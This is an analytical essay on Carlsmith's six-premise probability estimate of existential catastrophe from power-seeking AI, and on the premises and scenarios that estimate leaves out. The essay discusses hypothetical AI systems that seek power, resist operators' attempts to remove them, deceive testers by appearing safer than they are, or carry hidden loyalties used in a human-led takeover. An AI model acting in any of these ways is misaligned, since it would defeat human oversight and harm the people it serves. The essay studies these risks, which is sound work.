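# How the choice of premises shapes AI risk estimates, and whether anything tests that choice

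## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or some other irreversible outcome. There are no past cases to count, so any estimate of the probability has to rest on judgement. A common method is to list claims that together amount to the catastrophe, assign a probability to each, and multiply them. Critics can then dispute any of these probabilities, but there is usually no number attached to the decision to use these claims rather than others.

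The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded research on AI risks. Carlsmith divided the question into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He has since raised the figure to more than 10%.

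### The arithmetic

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability, so two well-informed people can have different credences in the same claim without either making an arithmetic mistake. A conditional probability is the probability that one claim is true, assuming that another is true.

If there is a 30% chance of heavy rain on Saturday, and a 50% chance that the referee calls off a football match when it rains heavily, the chance of both is 30% × 50%, or 15%. The second figure has to be the chance of a cancellation given heavy rain. If the overall chance of a cancellation is 20%, multiplying 30% by 20% gives 6%, which is far too low because heavy rain makes a cancellation more likely.

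The general form is the chain rule, which for three claims is P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), where the bar means "given". A premise chain applies this rule to a whole argument, so anyone estimating the probability of the fifth premise has to assume that the first four are true.

### Which AI systems count

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system needs all three properties to qualify.

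Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political and military strategy, and persuasion. The system can consist of many smaller systems working together. He acknowledges that this bar is low and that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers.

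Agentic planning means that a system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, also counts as a planner, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes a business plan because a user asked for one doesn't count either, unless it is choosing its words to advance some objective.

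A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

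None of these distinctions is sharp. Carlsmith lists confusion about planning and related abstractions among what he thinks are the most likely ways an argument like his could mislead.

### The six premises

Every premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070. In plain words:

1. It becomes possible, and affordable enough, to build APS systems.
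2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
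5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Premises 3 to 5 concern misaligned power-seeking, in which problems with an AI system's objectives lead it to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend.

The "incentives" in premise 2 include incentives to build something with a property nobody wants. For example, if people will buy tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. Premise 3 compares how hard it is to build safe and unsafe APS systems. It can be true even if safe systems are possible, so long as they are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using. It also concerns only the situations a system would meet in use, so a system with dangerous tendencies that nothing ever triggers counts as safe.

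The trillion dollars in premise 4 are 2021 dollars. By Carlsmith's figures, that is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl, but far less than the $16 trillion that one estimate put on Covid-19 in the United States alone. Premise 5 requires much more, since the loss of power must be permanent and affect nearly everyone. It can be met whether one AI system ends up in charge or thousands of competing ones do. Carlsmith compares the human position to that of chimpanzees today, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it.

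For premise 6, Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He takes this to mean, loosely, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach.

### From six numbers to 5%

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far are true |
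|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 is a personal forecast that draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. The expert opinion gave little guidance, because in surveys from 2017 the median probability of machines taking over all human work by 2066 ranged from 3% to over 50%, depending on how the question described that milestone. Carlsmith invites readers with different forecasts to use their own.

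He gives premise 2 a credence of 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for so many of the tasks people want done. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that specialised systems could do the work just as well without being APS systems, either individually or in combination.

Premises 3 and 5 lower the estimate most, each reducing the running total by more than half. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. He thinks it may be much easier to build one that avoids doing so in the circumstances it will actually face, and that ordinary testing should expose many problems before deployment. But a system might pretend to be safer than it is, or a company might knowingly deploy an unsafe one because the profits are large.

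Carlsmith assigns 65% to premise 4 because, if premise 3 is true, people are probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use. He goes no higher because smaller accidents should come first and serve as warnings, and because nearly everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. On premise 5, he stresses that a trillion dollars of damage is far from the end of human control, but adds that a world that has let that much damage happen is already in bad shape. He assigns 95% to premise 6 with little argument and says he has not thought about it very much.

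Carlsmith's 2021 credences imply a 13.5% chance of more than a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned power-seeking by 2070, a rarely quoted figure that appears in the table's last column. He expects humanity to recover in most of those cases. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two to the final 5% for power-seeking scenarios that do not strictly fit all six premises.

### What the number is for

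Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he used low guesses for all the premises, their product was about 1%, and when he used high guesses, it was about 40%. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. He does not think the premises are precise enough for a prediction market. He also worries that the scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", since such visions of the future generally turn out wrong, and that the people he discusses AI risk with are mostly friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He says he tried, "hazily", to account for both doubts in his credences.

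He published numbers anyway because readers learn very little from a phrase such as "significant risk". He said he hoped to make disagreement more productive. Someone who finds 5% absurd can identify the premise whose probability they reject, and several reviewers have assigned their own probabilities to the same six premises. This works well for disagreements about the listed premises, but it gives readers no way to record the view that the danger lies somewhere else altogether.

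Carlsmith presents his argument as one version of the worry about AI. He writes that there are "lots of other ways to be worried about AI", including other ways for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. He puts less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden leap in AI capabilities, on AI that improves itself, and on a single actor coming to dominate the world. He chose the year 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified, but the main arguments do not depend on that date.

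The 5% is the probability of one kind of catastrophe, reached by one kind of path before one date, so it is wrong to quote it as the chance that AI turns out disastrously.

### What changed after 2021

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note gives no new credences for the individual premises, and the 2021 ones remain in the text. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% would alone double the total. So would raising each of the first five premises by about a seventh, which turns 65% into 74% and 40% into 46%. Readers can't tell from the new total alone whether he had changed his mind about how soon APS systems will arrive, how hard they are to make safe, or how well people would recover from a failure.

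*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes a shorter version of the report, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", which Carlsmith says in a post is less than half as long as the original. In the passage he quotes from its conclusion, he again puts the risk above 10%, this time as the chance that he lives to see humanity "permanently and involuntarily disempowered" by AI systems.

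The premises did not change between the 2021 report and the 2025 chapter. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the argument to criticise it and says he took it directly from the 2025 chapter. His version has the same six claims in the same order, still with 2070 as the date, but he labelled each premise and dropped the conditional form in which each premise assumes the earlier ones. He calls the 2021 version "slightly expanded", which fits, since his wording is nearly identical to the summary in the 2021 report's abstract, and both leave out the APS definitions and the trillion-dollar threshold.

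Carlsmith's estimate roughly doubled, or more, between 2021 and 2025, while the list of premises did not change. Thorstad does not change the list either. He objects that the usual arguments do not show that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree, which counts against premises 3 and 4. The other objections he mentions each deny some other premise: that such systems are feasible by 2070, that the relevant kind of disempowerment will happen, or that it would be a catastrophe if it did.

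### Choices that come before the numbers

In an appendix to the 2021 report, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humans on the scale of an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. Using three premises instead of six did not change the other choices he had made before assigning any probabilities.

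Carlsmith had limited his estimate to systems that plan and understand what power would do for them, because the argument that power helps with almost any objective applies only to systems that pursue objectives. He had also limited it to harm from misaligned power-seeking. He reasons that other malfunctions can do great harm, but the power a system already has limits the damage, and the system will not fight to keep that power when people intervene. Nuclear contamination, similarly, is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. The outcome he chose is that AI systems humans no longer control permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. People could go extinct, or survive with no say over their future.

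## What a fixed list of premises leaves without a number

An existential catastrophe from AI could happen with all six of Carlsmith's premises true, or with at least one of them false. These two cases cover every possibility and don't overlap, so their probabilities add:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and all premises true) + P(catastrophe and some premise false)

Multiplying the six credences gives the probability that all the premises are true and catastrophe happens, since premise 6 makes the outcome an existential catastrophe. The total probability of catastrophe also includes the residual, which is the probability that it happens even though at least one premise is false. The six credences don't determine the size of the residual. Anyone who quotes their product as the probability of catastrophe in effect sets the residual to zero.

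The residual also depends on which catastrophe is being estimated. If it is an existential catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking by 2070, the residual contains only power-seeking scenarios in which at least one premise is false. If it is any existential catastrophe involving AI, the residual also contains, for example, a small group of people using obedient AI systems to seize permanent control.

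### Where the residual could come from

Carlsmith's 2021 credences imply about a 95% chance that at least one premise is false. The table splits that 95% according to which premise fails first. Each percentage is the chance that all the earlier premises are true, multiplied by the chance that this one is false if they are.

| First premise to fail | Chance | How a catastrophe might happen anyway |
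|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 35% | A system that falls short of the APS definition seeks power |
| 2. Strong incentives | 13% | Researchers build APS systems out of curiosity |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 31.2% | Someone unintentionally deploys a dangerous system that nobody found attractive |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 7.3% | People use AI systems that work as intended to take control |
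| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 8.1% | Humans keep some power but must share it with systems they can't correct |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 0.3% | A separate catastrophe happens as well |

The examples for premises 1 to 3 come from a footnote in Carlsmith's report. Elsewhere in the report, he discusses power-sharing and says the situation would probably be "quite dire" by then and might not be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power. Misuse by people could go in almost any row.

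To work out the residual, someone would have to judge the chance of catastrophe in each row, multiply it by the percentage shown, and add up the results. Because the rows total 95%, even small chances matter. If they averaged 1% across the rows, the residual would be nearly one percentage point. If they averaged 5.4%, it would be as large as the 5.1% that Carlsmith gets from the premises.

Carlsmith gives one reason to expect a low average, which is that he would feel much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests a more general reason in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the 2021 forum post in which Carlsmith shared his draft. Christiano argued that most events as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them don't happen.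 In his view, people take this one seriously because of a particular argument, and if they have no other evidence, they should ask how likely that argument is to be right. Applied to the residual, this means that when a premise fails, most of the reason for expecting a catastrophe is lost too.

That is persuasive for scenarios supported only by Carlsmith's argument, but much less so for scenarios with separate arguments. Misuse doesn't require AI systems to have bad objectives, and a group that wants to seize power with AI needs systems that will obey it. If premise 3 fails because safe systems turn out to be easy to build, misuse could become more likely. In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger, who thought Carlsmith's figure far too low, quoted a related complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky complained that people can make almost anything look improbable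 by listing conditions that must all hold without listing any alternatives.

### Coverage, division and vocabulary

Multiplying the premises' conditional probabilities is still valid, because the chain rule holds for any set of claims, even if they depend on one another or are a poor way to think about the subject. Someone who believes that planning has nothing to do with the danger from AI can still assign credences to Carlsmith's premises. They would get a low product and, if they were worried for other reasons, state a high residual. Someone whose credences obey the laws of probability reaches the same total whatever list they start from.

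An author who offers a list of premises as an estimate of the risk also takes a position on three other questions. The first is coverage, or how much of the risk the premises leave out. The second is division, or whether splitting the same event differently would have produced different numbers. The third is vocabulary, or whether words such as "agent", "power-seeking" and "disempowerment" describe what will actually happen.

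A single probability can express coverage completely, because it can account for every scenario outside the premises, including those nobody has thought of. It may be hard to judge, but so is the probability that humanity permanently loses power once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, and Carlsmith gave a figure for that.

Splitting the same argument into more or fewer premises can change people's estimates, though it wouldn't change a coherent reasoner's. Carlsmith worries that people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and that they may avoid very high probabilities, in which case every extra premise lowers the product. He adds that a very short list has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen. He chose these premises because they represent his main uncertainties in "chunks" that "feel roughly right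 to me".

The three-premise version in his appendix allows a small check on this. It drops the requirement of strong incentives and merges the last three steps into one, so every scenario that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three. The shorter version must therefore be at least as likely as the longer one. Yet its credences multiply to 4.6%, while the six multiply to 5.1%. To be consistent, its last credence would have to be at least 22.6% rather than 20%. The half-point gap is well within the imprecision Carlsmith admits to, but it is still an inconsistency. It also goes against the bias he was worried about, because the longer list produced the higher number.

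The appendix can't show much more than that. Carlsmith says he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also rewrote both versions in positive terms, as claims that things will go well, but each new credence is 100% minus the one it replaces, so the answers had to match. Experimenters can learn more by giving different people different splits of the same question. The credences in the chain don't measure how much the choice of split affected the result.

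The positive versions are also easy to misread. Their result of about 95% is the probability of avoiding the scenario in the premises, and it includes every future in which a premise fails and a catastrophe happens anyway. Carlsmith introduces these versions with the phrase "we'll be fine", but he labels the longer one more carefully, as the probability of avoiding "scenarios like the one discussed in the report".

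Vocabulary is the hardest of the three to express as a probability, because people have to agree on what a claim means before they can judge how likely it is. If the most powerful AI systems in 2070 do something that resembles planning in some ways but not in others, Premise 1 might be neither clearly true nor clearly false, and nobody could say whether Carlsmith's 65% had been a good forecast. People could estimate how likely experts are to agree on whether each premise came true. That would be useful, but we still wouldn't know how likely a catastrophe is if they can't agree.

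Carlsmith acknowledges that many of the concepts people use for advanced AI will probably change as people become familiar with it. He thinks "options-seeking" might be less misleading than "power-seeking". He also has no rigorous way to tell when unintended behaviour comes from a system's objectives rather than from some other fault. He suggests that, if necessary, people could stop talking about alignment and speak only of unintended behaviour, or even of catastrophic behaviour "whatever its source".

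Plainer words would make it easier to tell whether the premises had come true, but they would weaken the case for believing them. As Carlsmith points out, we can talk about AI systems that cause catastrophes without mentioning agents or objectives, but we would then need another reason to expect such behaviour. He is open to one based on how systems generalise from their training, but finds it weaker than the argument about planning and power.

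Loosely defined terms also make people's estimates harder to compare. Two reviewers can both give premise 3 a 40% credence while imagining different systems. Carlsmith acknowledges this and says the overall probability of permanent disempowerment seems less ambiguous than the premises leading to it. He encourages others to write more precise versions, but warns that too much precision can artificially narrow the range of scenarios that count.

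### Omitted and absorbed scenarios

An omitted scenario is a route to catastrophe on which at least one premise is false, so its probability belongs in the residual. An absorbed scenario is a route that fits the premises only if you read their terms broadly. Its probability belongs in the chain if you accept that reading and in the residual if you don't.

A reckless company's engineers might believe that their new system will probably try to gain power in ways they don't want, and deploy it anyway. The premises require power-seeking that the designers did not intend, and it is unclear whether designers who expected it and went ahead intended it. Carlsmith counts such cases as unintended, so the company's system can satisfy the premises, but he admits that this "isn't particularly principled". A stricter reading would rule the system out, even though the same things happen.

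His definition of planning is similarly broad. Systems that don't plan individually can count as a planner if they plan in combination. A reader who looks for planning in each system separately would put the same catastrophe in the residual.

How a reader treats such cases can change the published figure even if nobody's expectations change. Suppose someone thinks the total risk is 8%, with 5 points from the premises and 3 from elsewhere, including 2 from companies like the one above. If they switch to Carlsmith's reading of "unintended", those 2 points move to the premises, which then account for 7 points, leaving 1 from elsewhere. The total is still 8%, but the figure people are likely to quote rises from 5% to 7%.

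Wei Dai made much the same point about narrow definitions in the discussion of the draft. He wrote that an author could lower the estimate for "existential risk from misaligned AI" by defining it narrowly, which would push some of the danger into a broader category that has no estimate and could give readers a false sense of security. He asked Carlsmith for estimates of all existential risk from AI and of existential risk from every source. He thought the wider figures would help people decide which risks to prioritise and would make forecasters easier to compare, since some people are more optimistic than others about everything.

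Reading the terms broadly reduces the number of omitted scenarios, but it doesn't extend the reasons behind the credences to the added scenarios. Carlsmith chose his 40% for premise 3 with planning systems in mind. If a reader stretches "power-seeking" to include a very different process, the 40% applies to something Carlsmith wasn't considering, and the reader would need to judge the premise again.

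### What Carlsmith and Lifland put numbers on

Carlsmith quantifies some of the risk that his premises leave out. He says that a conclusion can be true when some of the premises are false, and he calls estimates based on his premises "lower bounds", even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone. To cover the catastrophes of that kind that his premises miss, he would add one or two percentage points to his 5%. The addition would make up between a sixth and just over a quarter of the new total. He calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled" and says that differences this small are lost in the noise.

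He gave a rougher limit in the forum discussion, where he told Bensinger that the premises captured most of his own credence in a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070. He thought that premise 1 was fairly easy to satisfy and that almost any such catastrophe would make premises 4 to 6 true, so premises 2 and 3 were the most likely to fail. They might fail if systems were built out of curiosity or deployed by accident, but he doubted that such scenarios made up more than about half of the risk. He asked anyone who put a lot of weight on other power-seeking scenarios to name them, and said he had not yet heard of strong candidates that might account for more than two-thirds of the risk.

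If half of the risk lay outside the premises, the most the limit allows, the residual would equal the product of the six credences. The total would then be about 10%, double the published figure, without a change to any credence. Adding one or two points gives only 6% or 7%. The two statements are compatible because the limit is a ceiling and the addition is a best guess.

Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% doesn't resolve this, because it's unclear whether the figure covers power-seeking scenarios outside the six premises. In the report's introduction, the May 2022 note with the new figure follows an estimate for scenarios in which all six premises are true. In the section on probabilities, the note describes the figure as his overall probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which would include the other scenarios. The ambiguity matters a lot if those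 scenarios could be half the risk, but hardly at all if they add only a percentage point or two.

He gives no number for catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking. In a footnote he mentions two kinds he left out: AI systems that "empower human actors in the wrong ways", and misaligned systems that cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power. His argument that systems which don't seek power are easier to stop applies to the second kind, but barely applies to people who misuse AI on purpose.

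Carlsmith's report lists eleven factors that could help an AI system gain power, including hacking, money and social influence. One commenter on the draft thought that ten of them applied equally to a small group of people in control of advanced AI. Carlsmith replied that misuse definitely concerned him and that the line between it and misalignment could be blurry, but that he wanted to focus on misalignment and leave the comparison for another time. Limiting the report's scope in this way is reasonable, but it leaves these misuse scenarios unquantified.

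Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, gave a figure for the wider category. His credences for the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He then put the chance of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI, whether or not it fits the premises, at roughly 35–40%. (He also objected to framing the question around avoiding catastrophe, which he thought biased estimates downwards.)

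Lifland's two figures imply a residual of 5 to 10 percentage points. The low end is about as large as the 5% Carlsmith first got from all six premises. But the residual is between a seventh and a quarter of Lifland's total, slightly less than the share implied by Carlsmith's adjustment. This is surprising, because Lifland's residual includes misuse and everything else that Carlsmith left out.

Lifland's credences leave a 70% chance that at least one premise is false, so a residual of 5 to 10 percentage points means a 7–14% chance of an AI catastrophe in those cases. Carlsmith's equivalent figure is 1–2%, but it counts only power-seeking catastrophes. Some of the gap must come from Lifland's counting other AI catastrophes as well. The rest could reflect disagreement about how much safer the world would be if the argument failed, but Lifland did not divide his residual among particular scenarios.

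### How much a small residual matters

Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's credences in his six premises and gets an estimate of 5.1%. A critic then persuades them to halve their credence in one premise. Halving any one credence halves the product, so the estimate falls by about 2.6 points. Another critic persuades them that there is a 3% chance of a catastrophe the premises leave out. That raises the estimate by more than the first critic lowered it, although none of the six premises has become more likely.

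Some premises can't move the estimate by 3 points even if the person becomes certain of them:

| Premise | Carlsmith's credence | Points gained if the credence rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 7.7 |
| 4 | 65% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 40% | 7.7 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.3 |

Settling the debate about strong incentives in Carlsmith's favour would therefore add less than half as much to the risk estimate as a 3-point residual. Only premises 3 and 5 are low enough that raising them could add more than the residual. So a reviewer who spends pages on premise 2 has good reason to spend at least a paragraph on the residual.

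The figures in the table are changes to the product, and the total risk will usually change by less. Making a premise certain rules out the futures in which it is false, along with any catastrophes in them. Halving a premise's probability makes those futures more likely, and some of them may also end in catastrophe.

Premise 2, that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, is an example. If the systems are feasible and the incentives are strong, Carlsmith's credences imply a 9.9% chance of catastrophe. As a purely hypothetical figure, the chance might be 4% when the incentives are weak, because a few researchers build the systems anyway. The total risk is then 5.7% with Carlsmith's 80% credence in strong incentives, and 4.1% if that credence is halved to 40%. Halving it lowers the product of the premises by 2.6 points but the total risk by only 1.5.

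A critic who lowers the probability of a premise has shown that one route to catastrophe is less likely. To estimate how much this reduces the overall risk, they also need the probability of catastrophe if the premise is false, which the list of premises doesn't include.

Even Carlsmith's high estimate of about 40% has the same gap, since it contains nothing for scenarios outside the listed premises.

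### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use an equation with the same form as the one for the residual. Their subject is expert reports which conclude that some disaster is extremely unlikely, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. They write X for the disaster and A for the claim that the report's argument is sound:

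P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

A report can give only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that probability comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

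Ord and colleagues say that this correction matters mainly for very low estimates. If the report's figure is moderately high, they expect the possibility of a flaw to change it very little, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. A reader might conclude that an estimate of 5% needs no correction of this kind.

That would be a mistake, because the two equations divide the possibilities differently. Ord and colleagues separate sound arguments from flawed ones, and in their example the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand. The equation for the residual separates futures in which all the premises are true from those in which at least one is false, and Carlsmith's credences imply a probability of about 95% for the second group. A 3% chance of catastrophe in that group adds almost 3 percentage points to the estimate, compared with 0.003 points when the same 3% is applied to a one in a thousand chance of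 a flaw.

The residual could be large even if Carlsmith's argument contains no mistake. If all six of his credences are right, 95% of the probability still lies in futures where some premise is false. Correcting a flaw in his reasoning could move the estimate up or down, but the residual is a probability, so it can only add to the product.

Ord and colleagues also distinguish between errors in a risk estimate's background theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculation. In a premise chain the calculation is a few multiplications, so the theory and the model deserve more attention. One question they raise about models is how much to include, such as whether astronomers working out if an asteroid will hit the Earth can consider only those two bodies or must include the Sun and other planets. They connect this with what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls "demarcation uncertainty",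 which is uncertainty about where to draw the boundaries of a problem. Whether a list of premises covers enough is the same kind of question.

Their example of a model that was too narrow is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. More careful work on the reactions already in the model would not have corrected the prediction.

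Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, based on its temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat. The error was in his theory, which left out the heat from radioactive decay because nobody had discovered it yet. Kelvin could have reserved some probability for an unknown source of heat, just as an author can state a residual probability for catastrophes nobody has imagined. But he could not have listed radioactivity as a premise, because physicists did not yet have the concept.

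## Whether the danger must come from AI systems that plan

Carlsmith's first five premises all concern APS systems, which plan and understand what power would do for them. If a catastrophe involves AI but no such system seeks power, at least one premise is false, however capable the AI is. Limiting the premises to these systems makes sense if most of the danger depends on AI systems doing their own planning, but it could exclude catastrophes in which people or collections of simpler systems do the planning.

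### What planning adds

Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs the electricity grid for two towns. Its designers want it to supply both, but a flaw in its objectives makes it cut one off during certain storms. He uses the example to show how a system can be misaligned and harmful without threatening humanity's future. The system would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or stopped the operators from removing it. To do either deliberately, it would have to work out that more computing power, or staying in charge, would help it achieve its objective.

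That step in Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems to have planning ability and strategic awareness. It relies on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different objectives will tend to seek power because power is useful for nearly any objective. He expects a system to seek power by default if it plans in pursuit of a flawed objective, if power would help, and if its model of the world is good enough for it to recognize that power would help. He accepts that this empirical claim could be wrong. Training might produce systems that plan well but never consider plans that involve seizing power, although he suspects this would be tricky to arrange.

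AI systems can learn to gather resources without obviously planning to. OpenAI trained teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the players only for hiding or finding each other, but they also learned to take control of the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith offers this as a simple case of AI systems discovering that resources are useful, but he says it isn't clear how much planning the players did.

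In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a questionnaire about the report with replies by Carlsmith, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that a system could, in principle, learn from experience anything it could work out by planning. A chess program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen, whether or not it looks ahead. But he also saw a reason to worry more about planners. He imagined a Bond villain who had to learn to take over the world by trial and error, as people learn to ride a bike. The villain would keep failing, and somebody would tell him to stop.

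Carlsmith replied that he was concerned with the planning a trained system does when it decides how to act, whatever process produced the system. He found it hard to see how anything could, for example, build a car on an unfamiliar planet from whatever materials are there without such planning. Taking over the world is a similar task, because nobody can practise it beforehand.

This is a good reason to think that an AI system acting alone would need to plan to take over and resist correction, but it isn't a reason to think that every AI catastrophe requires an AI that plans. Pathogens and computer viruses spread and persist without planning. Carlsmith mentions them but sets them apart because they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

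### Whether specialised systems could do the work

Carlsmith accepts that APS systems might play only a minor role. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and most other valuable tasks may not either. He also distrusts the argument that AI systems must plan to do a task because people do, since similar predictions have a poor record. The self-driving cars that existed when he wrote, for example, had very little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that people might have expected them to need. He would take substantial comfort if APS systems turned out to have no special advantage.

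Several specialised systems might still form a planner when combined. In Carlsmith's example, a company automates its chief executive's strategic work. One system proposes plans, another predicts what each would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. None of them has the goal of making the company money within the law, but together they act as a planner would, and Carlsmith counts them as a single planning system.

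Garfinkel thought this might put very different things in the same category. Thousands of people and many pieces of software contributed to the International Space Station, and he expected automated engineering to remain similarly divided. It might be more useful to compare such an arrangement to an institution than to a human mind. Serious problems might come from how people connect the systems rather than how they train each one, and keeping humans involved in some steps would be a more promising safeguard. He suggested that the report focus on unified systems, and perhaps define APS systems so that a loose network of thousands of models wouldn't count.

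Carlsmith was "also not sure" whether the difference matters. He pointed out that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour by treating it as a very big person would often be wrong. He hesitated to narrow the definition because people who expect modular systems might then conclude that the problems he describes would not arise. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that working on it had made him more aware of how many jobs non-APS systems might handle, especially if people did some of the work.

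A catastrophe caused by such a network is an absorbed scenario, and much of Carlsmith's case for premise 3 doesn't easily apply to it. He worries that training will give a system objectives that produce good behaviour in training and bad behaviour elsewhere, but the danger from a network could come from how people connect thousands of models. He partly answers this by saying that much of the useful thinking would probably still happen inside the trained models, so problems with training would remain.

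Garfinkel gave premise 2, which concerns incentives to build planners, the same 80% credence as Carlsmith. But he gave premise 3 only 15%, partly because he doubted that AI systems have "objectives" in the way the argument suggests. Replacing only Carlsmith's credence in premise 3 with Garfinkel's lowers Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5.1% to 1.9%.

### When people supply the planning

An AI system that doesn't plan could still be dangerous if the people using it do the planning. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is better than any human at hacking and persuasion but has no aims of its own. Officials choose which governments to infiltrate, when to wait and what to do if someone becomes suspicious, and the system carries out their instructions. If the officials gained permanent control over everyone else, nearly all of humanity would have lost power even though no AI system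 had sought power for itself.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is a small-scale precedent for harm from software that does not plan. The worm was sophisticated, but people chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the operation.

Carlsmith's definition of an APS system excludes systems that write plans on request but pursue no objectives. A would-be dictator could ask such a system for a complete strategy and then carry it out.

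Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* uses "misuse" for catastrophes that result from human decisions about how to use AI, which could happen even if people solved the alignment problem. The term covers reckless deployment as well as deliberate harm. This overlaps somewhat with Carlsmith's subject, since he counts power-seeking as unintended even if the designers expected it and deployed the system anyway. Someone could reasonably call the resulting catastrophe either misuse or misalignment.

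AI could make coups easier because seizing and holding a country has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall, and conspirators can reveal the plot. A leader who could replace these people with AI systems would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

There are several ways to get that kind of control. A head of state could order the military's AI systems to obey them personally, whatever the law said. An insider at an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which might go unnoticed until governments and armies relied on them. A small group could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design, and act before rivals caught up.

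A commenter said that ten of Carlsmith's eleven ways of gaining power also suited a small group, and suggested checking whether that part of the report would read differently if "power-hungry small group" replaced "misaligned AI system" throughout. Most of the methods would still make sense, but Carlsmith's six premises would not, because they require the AI itself to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend.

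### Whether the premises cover a human-led takeover

A defender could argue that the premises do cover the intelligence agency. The officials and their AI system together have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand power, so perhaps they form an APS system. On this view, a human-led takeover differs only in which part of the system does the planning.

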